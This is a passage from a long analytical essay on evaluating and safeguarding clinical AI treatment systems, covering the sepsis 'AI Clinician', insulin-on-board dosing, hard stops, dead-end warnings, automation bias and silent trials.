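The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Survival meant living to 90 days for the Boston patients, but the second database recorded only deaths in hospital. The developers gave no smaller rewards during treatment, because nobody knows the best blood pressure or urine output for an individual patient, and treatments that improve such measurements have sometimes reduced survival. They set the discount factor at 0.99.

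The program then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, and worked out which treatments led most reliably to survival. For each state, it excluded any treatment that doctors had given five times or fewer. This limit is loose, because a treatment tried six times could still qualify, and six good results in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

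The developers built 500 versions of the model, each with its own clusters, and chose the one with the best estimated score on Boston patients held back from training. They then tested that version on the second database without changing it.

### The claimed result

Using weighted records, Komorowski estimated a score of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to +100. The AI Clinician did at least as well as the doctors in 96.1 per cent of 2,000 random resamplings of the data. It recommended vasopressors 35 per cent of the time, about twice as often as doctors gave them, and it recommended less fluid. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its recommendations.

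Those scores are too good to take literally. Komorowski calculated that a score of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 1.5 per cent, whereas 18.9 per cent of the Boston patients had died by day 90. When he simulated patients using the learned model, only 0.014 per cent died under the AI Clinician's policy. He called these figures overoptimistic. An unweighted version of the estimate came to 2.3 trillion, although the maximum possible score is 100.

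The thesis does contain one sign that the model matched its data. When simulated patients received the treatments doctors usually gave, 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent in the records. But the same model produced the 0.014 per cent figure, and its accuracy for usual treatments is little evidence that it is accurate for treatments doctors rarely choose.

### Late harms the system could not register

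The AI Clinician had a longer horizon than many later systems. Its reward counted deaths up to 90 days, and its state included a running fluid balance, which gave it some memory. The table lists what it could still miss.

| Harm | What the state included | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid overload | Fluid balance since admission | None unless the patient died |
| Fingers, toes or bowel lost after high doses of vasopressor | Current dose, but not total dose or duration | None unless the patient died |
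| Lasting kidney damage | Current creatinine and urine output | None: a survivor on dialysis counted as +100 |
| Lasting weakness or memory problems | Level of consciousness only | None |
| Death after day 90 | Nothing | Counted as survival |

Even the fluid balance was less useful than it appeared, because the records included fluid given before admission for only 54.5 per cent of the Boston patients and 31.2 per cent of those in the second database. For the other patients, a litre given in the emergency department could be missing from the total.

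Clustering then lost some of the detail that the records did contain. Komorowski tested how much each measurement affected which state a patient was assigned to by deleting half of its values. Total output and the fluid given in the current four hours had the most effect, and the running fluid balance was not among the top ten. Two patients whose balances differed by a litre or more could therefore end up in the same state and receive the same advice.

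Komorowski also tested whether the states had the Markov property. He simulated patients moving between them and concluded that they did, because the time patients spent in each state closely followed the curve expected of a process with no memory. However, the simulation used the model's own transition probabilities, which depend only on the present state, so it would have produced this curve whether or not real patients' histories mattered. A better test would compare the later outcomes of patients in the same state who had previously received different amounts of fluid.

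Another problem is that the record ends long before the final outcome. A patient might be gravely ill two days after the onset of sepsis, recover through weeks of care that was not in the model's data, and be alive on day 90. The program then attributes the survival to the last recorded dose. It also attributes a death in the second month to the last recorded dose, even if the patient looked well at two days. Komorowski found that this had distorted some recommendations.

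He suggested giving outcomes less weight the later they occur after the record ends. That would reduce the noise, but like any heavy discounting, it would also remove much of the evidence of late harm.

### Why treating nobody can score well

Three of the AI Clinician's authors, including Komorowski, co-wrote the most instructive criticism, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team looked for ways a bad policy could appear good, using records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and the same four-hour steps and 25 treatment combinations as the AI Clinician.

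The systems' learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Hardly any had gone untreated, so the records contained almost no evidence of harm from withholding treatment. The program therefore ranked withholding treatment above aggressive treatment, which had a known high death rate.

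Evaluating a policy on old records may not catch this mistake. Gottesman and colleagues compared several policies using a common weighted estimate, and the policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored best. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched that policy, and they were healthier to begin with.

The learned policy also matched few patients. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had received the treatment it recommended at every step. Their records lasted 3.7 steps on average, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, whose records averaged six steps.

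These short stays seriously limit how well the estimate can measure cumulative harm. Fluid overload and the effects of prolonged vasopressor treatment take time to develop, but the estimate depends mostly on patients who left intensive care or died within a day. Collecting more records would not remove this bias.

Earlier work had found that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's. Gottesman and colleagues also tested this kind of evidence. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose for a learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. All three produced similar U-shaped curves in which mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

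This is because sicker patients receive larger doses. Most recommended doses were also so small compared with the largest doses doctors gave that they were close to zero on the graph. A small gap between the recommended dose and the dose given therefore mostly identified patients who needed little treatment. The original finding is consistent with a good policy, but a useless policy would also produce it.

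In another experiment, the researchers let the program choose only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. This difference disappeared when the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors. It had been recommending ventilation for patients who needed more care because it had no other treatment to recommend. The AI Clinician could have a similar problem, since it controls only two treatments and cannot recommend antibiotics, surgery or a diuretic to remove excess fluid.

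Gottesman and a group that again included the AI Clinician's developers published guidelines in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019. They advised readers to check whether the software had the information that influenced doctors' decisions, how much of the data was relevant to the new policy, and whether the policy was likely to work as intended with future patients.

### Jeter's challenge and the developers' reply

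Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) were more hostile in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their own version of the model and questioned almost every part of the original. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

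The most serious dispute again concerned the policy of giving no drugs, which had scored higher than doctors in most of Jeter's tests. The developers replied that the estimate for such a policy uses only the healthiest patients, so nobody should compare it with the score for doctors. They added that the AI Clinician's policy is very different, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

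That reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But its score may still have the same bias, because the patients whose doctors agreed with the system may have been less sick than average. The developers wrote that they saw no sign of this. To settle the question, they would have to show how ill the heavily weighted patients were when treatment began and how long they stayed.

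Jeter and colleagues also showed the course of one patient whose blood pressure stayed low while their model recommended doses that looked wrong. The AI Clinician's developers replied convincingly that this example was not evidence about their system, because the critics had trained a different model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Leaving out patients who had received only one treatment, or neither, also removed many of the decisions about whether to start one. The patient was unusual too, since the doctors had apparently accepted a mean blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little change in the vasopressor dose.

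The critics argued that the reward should give more weight to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. The developers had the better case, at least for late harm. They pointed out that doctors trying to improve blood pressure and urine output often give too much fluid, which can damage organs later. A reward based on those measurements would teach a program to do the same. But a reward based only on survival does not count organ damage in patients who live. To avoid both faults, a designer has to record that damage separately.

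The developers defended the system as cautious by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the treatment it recommended. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5 per cent or fewer had chosen it. More than half of the doctors had chosen it in only 15.6 per cent of states.

They conceded that four-hour steps were coarse and said later versions might use shorter ones. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a research project and nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

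### Small changes in design, large changes in advice

A policy that reflects something true about sepsis should stay much the same when researchers make small changes to how they prepare the data. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering step on the same records, again with 100 states but with different random starting points. The new policies matched the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 per cent.

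Komorowski found that missing data could also have a large effect. Deleting 10 per cent of the values at random moved 28 per cent of the records to a different state, and deleting 20 per cent moved 43 per cent. Not every move changes the recommendation, but a patient could receive different advice simply because their laboratory results arrived late.

Without the rule about rarely used treatments, the system recommended vasopressors about 70 per cent of the time, twice as often as the final version did. Komorowski attributed this to rare transitions in the records, some of which were probably errors. If a few very sick patients appear to recover suddenly after an unusual dose, the system may learn to recommend that dose to everyone in the same state.

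One of the states he examined, for example, covered stable patients late in their stay. Doctors gave them neither fluid nor vasopressor 86 per cent of the time. The system recommended a small amount of fluid, which would probably do no harm, but it also gave a high value to the largest dose of vasopressor, which doctors had used 1.9 per cent of the time. Komorowski described some of these highly rated treatments as clinically odd.

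Mingyu Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a more modern learning system for sepsis treatment was also sensitive to its inputs, its reward, its time steps and even its random seed. A reviewer should therefore ask developers to train a policy several times and show how often the versions agree. Frequent disagreement means much of the advice comes from the researchers' arbitrary choices, though agreement would not prove that the advice is right.

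### The length of a time step

Nearly every sepsis study copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. In November 2025, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours using the same 18,377 intensive care stays. A neural network summarised each patient's earlier measurements and treatments, so the policies drew on more of the patient's history than the AI Clinician did. The researchers then tested each policy on data divided into steps of all four lengths.

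The table shows the results on one-hour data for the more stable of two versions of the method. The doctors' score was 94.1.

| Step used in training | Estimated score (95% confidence interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 |

The researchers concluded that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable performance overall, but the evidence for this is thin. Across the 16 combinations of training and test steps for this version, only one confidence interval was entirely above the doctors' score, and only slightly. On four-hour data, the four policies' scores differed by about half a point. The study gives researchers good reason to stop treating four hours as the natural choice, but it doesn't show that a shorter step would save lives.

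It also tracked harm over a shorter period than the system it was meant to improve. Each record lasted at most 80 hours, and a policy earned a reward if the patient survived to discharge or to the end of the record. The death rate was 5.9 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent at 90 days among the AI Clinician's Boston patients. The two groups differed in other ways, but many patients who died later probably counted as successes.

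Fixed steps cause a different problem in clinical use, because doctors don't make decisions every four hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial from 2026, found that policies trained on a fixed schedule adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. Testing them on records divided into the same fixed steps did not reveal this weakness, so a policy could pass retrospective tests and still fail when decisions came at irregular intervals.

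### Treatment recorded before it was given

Dividing time into steps can also mix up what happened before a treatment with what happened after it. Suppose a doctor gives the woman with sepsis a litre of fluid at 12.15 and her blood pressure rises by 1 p.m. A program that averages everything between noon and 4 p.m. records a fairly good blood pressure and a litre of fluid in the same step. If it treats that blood pressure as the reason for the fluid, it has used information that the doctor could not have had at 12.15.

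Tang, Parbhoo and colleagues reported this time-shift error in sepsis research in June 2026. The remedy is to pair the measurements from one step with the treatment in the next, as the time-step study already did. The AI Clinician may not have done this, because its state includes the fluid and vasopressor given in the current four hours, and the same quantities define its action. If both came from the same step, the state already contained the action that the program was meant to learn.

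Komorowski did check a related problem. Some blood tests take hours to come back, so the program might have had results before the doctors did. He delayed those results by four hours, and the estimated score barely changed, from 84.5 to 85.1. But he did not delay blood pressure or the other measurements that respond to treatment within minutes, so the test could not rule out the larger error.

A shift of four hours can distort a limit on the total dose, even when the injury appears weeks later. Suppose that in the records a fourth litre of fluid often causes harm, and the running total for each step already includes the litre given in that step. The program learns to refuse a litre when the total is four. At the bedside, the total is only three when the doctor is deciding about the fourth litre, so the program allows it and refuses only the fifth.

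### Newer policies for vasopressin and glucocorticoids

More recent studies have addressed narrower questions. The OVISS study (*JAMA*, 2025) examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving noradrenaline. It trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others, using hourly data for up to 120 hours.

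The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. It also tended to start the drug earlier, when patients were on a lower dose of noradrenaline. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment resembled the policy had 19 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital. This is better evidence than an unadjusted comparison of mortality and dose, and a single decision about one drug is easier to study than a choice among 25 dose combinations every four hours. However, the adjustment can't correct for reasons for treatment that doctors did not record.

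The main outcome was death in hospital, so the headline result would count a patient who survived with an injury from vasopressin only as a survivor. The drug can reduce blood flow to the fingers, toes and bowel. The policy would give it to nearly three times as many patients, so even an uncommon injury matters. If vasopressin seriously injured 2 per cent of the people who received it (an invented figure), serious injuries would rise from about 6 to 17 per 1,000 patients. A full evaluation would have to weigh those injuries against any lives saved and follow survivors after discharge to see which injuries were permanent.

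The August 2026 glucocorticoid policy makes one decision a day. Daily steps are short enough to follow the drugs' effect on blood glucose, but the slower harms to the adrenal glands and bones are harder to capture.

The policy's training database, MIMIC-IV, records deaths for up to a year after discharge, as well as later visits to the same Boston hospital. A researcher could use it to study late mortality, but it would not include a collapsed vertebra treated elsewhere. It would also omit most steroid courses prescribed by a family doctor, so a running total of a patient's steroid use could start too low.

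### At the bedside

Komorowski planned to move towards clinical use in stages. The software would first run in real time without affecting care, so that researchers could compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. Small pilot studies would follow. Doctors would be free to ignore the advice, and he did not intend to let the system control infusions by itself. The AI Clinician XP2 study, the planned test in British hospitals, is part of this programme. Its registry entry contains no patient results.

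The team has also studied how doctors respond to the advice. In a 2023 experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for written cases. The AI Clinician's suggestions were close to past treatment in some of the 24 cases but not in others. Seeing the AI's suggestion significantly influenced the doses doctors chose. Adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence, and doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not predict whether the explanations had influenced them.

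Doctors' influence on each other is harder to separate from the software's influence, and advice may also affect choices it never mentions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a grid of possible treatments, which experts had scored for quality, to distinguish physicians who chose a plan the AI had mentioned from those who chose a neighbouring plan or something else. This is a better measure than agreement alone, because a doctor who rejects a recommended dose may still move towards it.

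Neither experiment could reveal cumulative harm, because the doctors' choices did not affect a real patient. The main lesson for designers is that a doctor's approval is a weak safeguard if the advice has shifted the doctor's judgement. If the software recommends slightly too much fluid at every step, doctors might reduce each dose a little and still give much more in total than they would have chosen alone.

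Only a randomised trial could show whether patients do better when their doctors have such a system. In 2019 Komorowski wrote that he knew of no randomised trial of a reinforcement learning adviser in any acute clinical setting. In a May 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues described most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment in sepsis as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. The published evidence for the AI Clinician, the OVISS policy and the glucocorticoid policy also comes from old records, and none of it comes from randomised trials of these systems.

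### Which faults concern harm over time

Some faults are general to offline reinforcement learning and would remain even if every effect of fluids and vasopressors appeared within an hour and then vanished. Doctors would still treat the sickest patients differently, and the records would still hold few examples of unusual treatments. A program could still recommend an untested option, give different advice after the patient data were clustered again, or mix up measurements taken before and after a dose. A reviewer should look for these faults in any policy, including one for a single decision.

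Other faults would disappear in that imaginary case. It would no longer matter that a litre of fluid given in the emergency department was missing from the data, that the reward treated a survivor on dialysis as a complete success, or that a death two months later was attributed to the last recorded dose. The loss of matching patients over a long course of treatment belongs partly to both groups, because it weakens every estimate but removes the patients with the longest exposure first.

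More records from more hospitals would give better evidence about rare treatments, and shorter time steps would make the order of events clearer. Neither would reveal injuries that appear after the records end. To account for those injuries, a developer needs records that continue after discharge and a reward or limit that counts an injury even when the patient survives.

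## Limits and clinician review while the system is in use

Tests on old records end before a new system treats anyone, but once the system is in use, its software can add up what each patient has received, withhold a dose or require a test. These safeguards work best when a measurement changes before the injury, while there is still time to act.

Automated insulin delivery is the most mature example and has its own regulatory requirements. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that patients using it spent about five hours less per day with high glucose and that their time with low glucose did not change significantly.

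### Insulin on board

Rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours after a dose. Insulin on board is an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, similar to the decaying running totals described earlier. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that calculates it as a straight-line decline. If insulin acts for four hours, the pump counts 5 units of a 10-unit dose as still active after two hours and subtracts them from any correction it suggests.

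*AIDCare* gives a typical formula for the next dose:

dose = C/r + (G − G*)/s − insulin on board,

in which C is the carbohydrate in the meal, r is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit covers, G is the present glucose, G* is the target and s is how far one unit lowers glucose. The result can't fall below zero or rise above a fixed maximum.

Suppose a woman's glucose is 240 mg/dL (13.3 millimoles per litre), her target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40. She isn't eating, so she needs 120/40 = 3 units. An hour later, a quarter of the insulin has acted and her glucose is 210. A calculator that used only this reading would recommend another 90/40 = 2.25 units. But 2.25 units of the first dose are still active, enough to bring her to 120, so the correct dose is zero. Taking the extra insulin, which doctors call insulin stacking, would lower her glucose toward 30 mg/dL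 (1.7 millimoles per litre), which can cause seizures or unconsciousness.

The subtraction is accurate only if the assumed duration of insulin action is accurate. If the software in this example assumes two hours and the insulin really acts for four, it will count only 1.5 units as active after the first hour and give 0.75 units more. After the second hour it will treat the first dose as finished and give another 0.94 units. Her glucose then falls toward about 53 mg/dL (2.9 millimoles per litre), although both extra doses were small. If the assumed duration is too long, the software gives too little insulin and her glucose stays high for longer than necessary.

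*An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* gives a range of two to eight hours for the duration of insulin action. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* reports that there is no agreed standard for choosing this duration and that many patients and clinicians enter times that are too short. About 42 per cent of the users in *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* had chosen less than four hours.

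A short setting may do little harm if the pump can also respond to a glucose sensor. Bassi, Spacco and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, followed 91 young people, most of whom shortened the setting from three hours to two. After three months, their time in range had risen from 71.9 to 75.0 per cent, with no significant rise in time below range. The pump gave more automatic corrections and, in the first month, slightly less background insulin. The study had no comparison group. It also excluded people with a recent severe low or a lot of time below range, so it provides little evidence about those at most risk.

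Even a good running total has limits. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* notes that one common system, Control-IQ, cannot suspend a mealtime or correction dose that it has already delivered. The displayed total may also be incomplete. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the "active insulin" figure in another system, CamAPS FX, leaves out insulin that the algorithm gives automatically. Users have to turn the phone sideways to see more complete information.

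### Planning for the patients who do worst

An insulin controller can meet its targets on average while a few patients spend hours each day with low glucose. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, October 2026) describes a controller that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Every five minutes, it predicts the next hour of glucose for many possible series of doses. It simulates each series with different sensor and pump errors, then scores it by the average of the worst fifth of the results. It also penalises any series for which its five models' predictions diverge.

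The researchers used ten virtual patients to compare this with a controller that planned for the average result. The table shows the percentage of time that glucose was below 70 mg/dL (3.9 millimoles per litre). The worst-affected fifth is only two patients.

| Condition | All patients: average planning | All patients: tail-risk planning | Worst fifth: average planning | Worst fifth: tail-risk planning |
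|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 6.1 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 11.0 |
| Noisy sensor | 10.2 | 6.8 | 38.2 | 30.5 |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 13.6 | 9.2 | 45.1 | 37.4 |
| Doses delayed by five minutes | 12.9 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 34.0 |

The new method did better in every row, and without faults its average time with low glucose fell below the usual clinical limit of 4 per cent. But when one sensor reading in twenty was missing, the worst-affected patients still had low glucose for about nine hours a day.

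The figures have no confidence intervals, and another comparison in the paper gives 7.3 per cent, not 11.0, for what appears to be the same controller and group. The planner also plans only an hour ahead, which is about when insulin's effect peaks.

A separate safety layer capped each dose at 3 units and limited how much it could differ from the previous dose. It altered every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.7 units, so the results depend heavily on these caps. Glucose still reached unsafe levels with the caps enforced. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the caps to each patient's sensitivity to insulin, the share of altered doses fell to 72 per cent and the average time with glucose below range fell to 3.2 per cent. A reviewer should ask for each patient's results and what the controller does when readings stop arriving.

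### Hard stops and required tests

A hard stop blocks a recommendation or order, whereas a doctor can dismiss an ordinary alert. The simplest kind of hard stop depends only on elapsed time. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (2026) recommends that hospital staff not give a rapid-acting correction dose within three hours of the last rapid-acting dose, even if a high-glucose alarm sounds. Software could enforce this rule, or block a dose of doxorubicin that would take a patient over her lifetime limit.

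Hard stops change behaviour much more than alerts do, and that makes them risky. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a near-hard stop on prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57 per cent of these stops, compared with 13.5 per cent of ordinary alerts. But the researchers ended the trial early because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A named senior clinician therefore needs to be able to override a hard stop quickly, and the system should record the reason.

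Software can also withhold its recommendation for the next dose until someone has done a test, such as creatinine for gentamicin or an INR for warfarin. American pharmacies worked under a similar rule for decades with clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy infection-fighting white blood cells. They could not dispense it without a recent blood count. The American regulator dropped the requirement in 2025, partly because it was keeping patients from a drug they needed.

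A rule that withholds the next recommendation until a test is done can't enforce a test after the final dose, because no recommendation follows. With doxorubicin, most of the measured falls in heart function came after treatment had ended. The system should book a post-treatment heart scan when it recommends the first dose, and name the person who will follow up if the patient doesn't attend.

### When the system should abstain

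A system should give no recommendation when the patient is too unlike the people in its data. For cumulative harm, the comparison has to include past treatment. The two women with breast cancer had matching readings, but one had received 120 mg/m² of doxorubicin and the other 420 mg/m². If the records held 2,000 similar patients at the lower total and a dozen at the higher one, a check that compared only current readings would allow a recommendation for both women.

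Developers often assume that when software abstains, doctors decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician restored part of the lost accuracy. But the clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

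The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would choose less well. A system that abstains should at least give its reason, such as "few past patients had received this much".

### Warnings that recovery is becoming unlikely

Software can also look for treatments to avoid instead of the best one to give. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. Their method learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. If Q(s, a) is the resulting value of treatment a in state s, then −Q(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of death after that treatment, assuming the best care from then on. A policy π should satisfy

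π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a).

If a treatment leaves at least an 80 per cent chance of death, for example, the policy should choose it no more than 20 per cent of the time. In a true dead end, the rule excludes every option, so a warning is useful only if it comes before that point. A second network estimates the chance of recovery as a check on the first.

The researchers trained the system on MIMIC-III sepsis records and tested it on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. It flagged as harmful more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients a day before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Its estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatment may have contributed to the patients' decline, or the doctors may have been responding to it.

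Two days before death, the system flagged 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. Applied to the whole test group, those rates would mean flagging about eight patients who died and five who survived. Longer-lasting flags were more reliable. About a third of the patients who died stayed flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors.

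A red flag is also much weaker evidence than the definition of a dead end suggests. Death is certain in a true dead end, but the system raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death was only 25 per cent. Some recorded deaths followed a decision to withdraw life support, so the system may partly have learned to predict when doctors would withdraw it. If a hospital treated the flags as proof that care was futile, the flags could become self-fulfilling. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the system at a second hospital, and they warn against using the flags alone to deny anyone treatment.

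In 2023, Taylor Killian and two colleagues published a version that estimates the range of possible outcomes instead of the average. They reported that it gave warnings ten hours earlier on average and made 20 per cent more detections. Both versions treat death in intensive care as the bad outcome. A designer could instead use permanent dialysis or hearing loss, but would need records that follow patients for long enough to include it.

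### Will a doctor catch the harm?

Many developers treat the doctor's approval as the last safeguard, and it is a fairly good one against a single dangerous recommendation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing advice from what they believed was an AI system. For two patients, the advice was an extreme overdose or underdose.

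The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent if requests for senior help are included. They would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones. Two junior doctors gave in when the nurse argued for the unsafe advice.

Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical care physicians each received one of three types of AI advice on complex cases. Those given simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice. Those given a less prescriptive type of advice chose the best treatment 42.9 per cent of the time.

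Other, less reassuring experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

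Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose answers were error-free. The newsletter writer Patel reports that the error-free group scored 84.9 per cent and the other group 14 percentage points less.

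Some of this research may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies with clear effects used paid online workers who had little reason to check anything. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes showed no sign of being copied from the chatbot's assessments.

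### A slow sequence is a different test

None of the reports on these experiments describes a test in which one patient received a series of slightly harmful recommendations. Festor and colleagues say they asked for a single decision on each of six patients. Most randomised evidence on language models as diagnostic aids also comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026).

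There are good reasons to expect doctors to do worse with a sequence. The unsafe doses in the simulated ward were extreme, while a dose 10 per cent too high looks ordinary. The safe advice also had more influence on fluids, shifting the doctors' doses by an average of 80 millilitres an hour, compared with 40 for the unsafe advice. If advice kept the dose 80 millilitres an hour higher for a day, the patient would receive an extra 1.9 litres.

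Checking a sequence of recommendations also takes more work than checking one. A doctor can judge a single dose from the monitor, but to judge the total she may have to add up three days of charts, including doses that colleagues on other shifts approved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that clinicians defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

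Explanations of the current recommendation are unlikely to prompt that work. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 of the doctors from the simulated ward wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but not clearly longer at the explanations beside it, though the group was too small to rule out a difference. They also didn't look back at the patient's chart more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

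### What the reviewer needs on screen

The screen should therefore show the total next to the proposed dose. It should also give the limit, the date counting began, any treatment the total leaves out, and the date and result of the last relevant test.

A projection would help more than a running total alone. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for sepsis in which a doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the patient's estimated risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan. The same design could project a running total. At noon, the doctors of the woman with sepsis would have seen that a litre every four hours would bring her to four litres by 8 p.m., which would have made the order for a second litre look less routine.

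Projections shouldn't produce frequent alerts. Sivaraman and colleagues note that clinicians often complain about systems that flag irrelevant cases or problems they already know about. A display that is always visible but interrupts clinicians only when the projected total crosses the limit would be less disruptive.

The hospital can also measure how far the software is shifting treatment. If doctors enter their own dose before they see the recommendation, as they did in the simulated ward, the system can add up the differences for each patient. Gaps of 80 millilitres are easy to dismiss one at a time, but they can add up to nearly two litres in a day. Researchers could test both displays by taking doctors through several days of one simulated patient's care, with every recommendation slightly too high, and showing the totals to only half the doctors.

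## Trials and follow-up long enough to see late harm

A hospital can display running totals from the first day it uses a system, but learning whether the recommended treatment harms patients takes much longer. Developers can first run a silent trial to check that the software works on current patients, then look for harm in a controlled trial and through surveillance after release.

### Running the software silently

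In a silent trial, the software makes recommendations for patients in real time, but their clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. On old data, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it ranked an infant with a blockage above one without it 90 per cent of the time. On new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin. The infants' ages, the image format and the mix of left and right kidneys had all changed. After the developers corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

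A silent trial can also test whether a treatment recommendation system tracks past doses correctly. Pharmacists can add up some patients' doses by hand and compare the results with the software's totals. If the software predicts the next day's drug level, researchers can check that prediction too, provided they enter the dose the doctor actually gave.

A silent trial can't reveal harm from following the software's advice, because nobody follows it. Researchers also can't add up the silent recommendations to find how much treatment patients would have received. Suppose the software recommends a litre of fluid at 8 a.m. and the doctor gives none. The patient's blood pressure stays low, so the software recommends another litre at noon and again at 4 p.m. The log contains recommendations totalling three litres, although one litre at 8 a.m. might have been enough. As Zhao points out, a policy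 that changes treatment also changes the situations it is applied to next, and it may be less reliable in those.

Researchers run silent trials in very different ways and without clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A silent trial that tests a running total should last at least as long as a full course of treatment, so that gaps in the records have time to appear.

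### How many patients, and for how long

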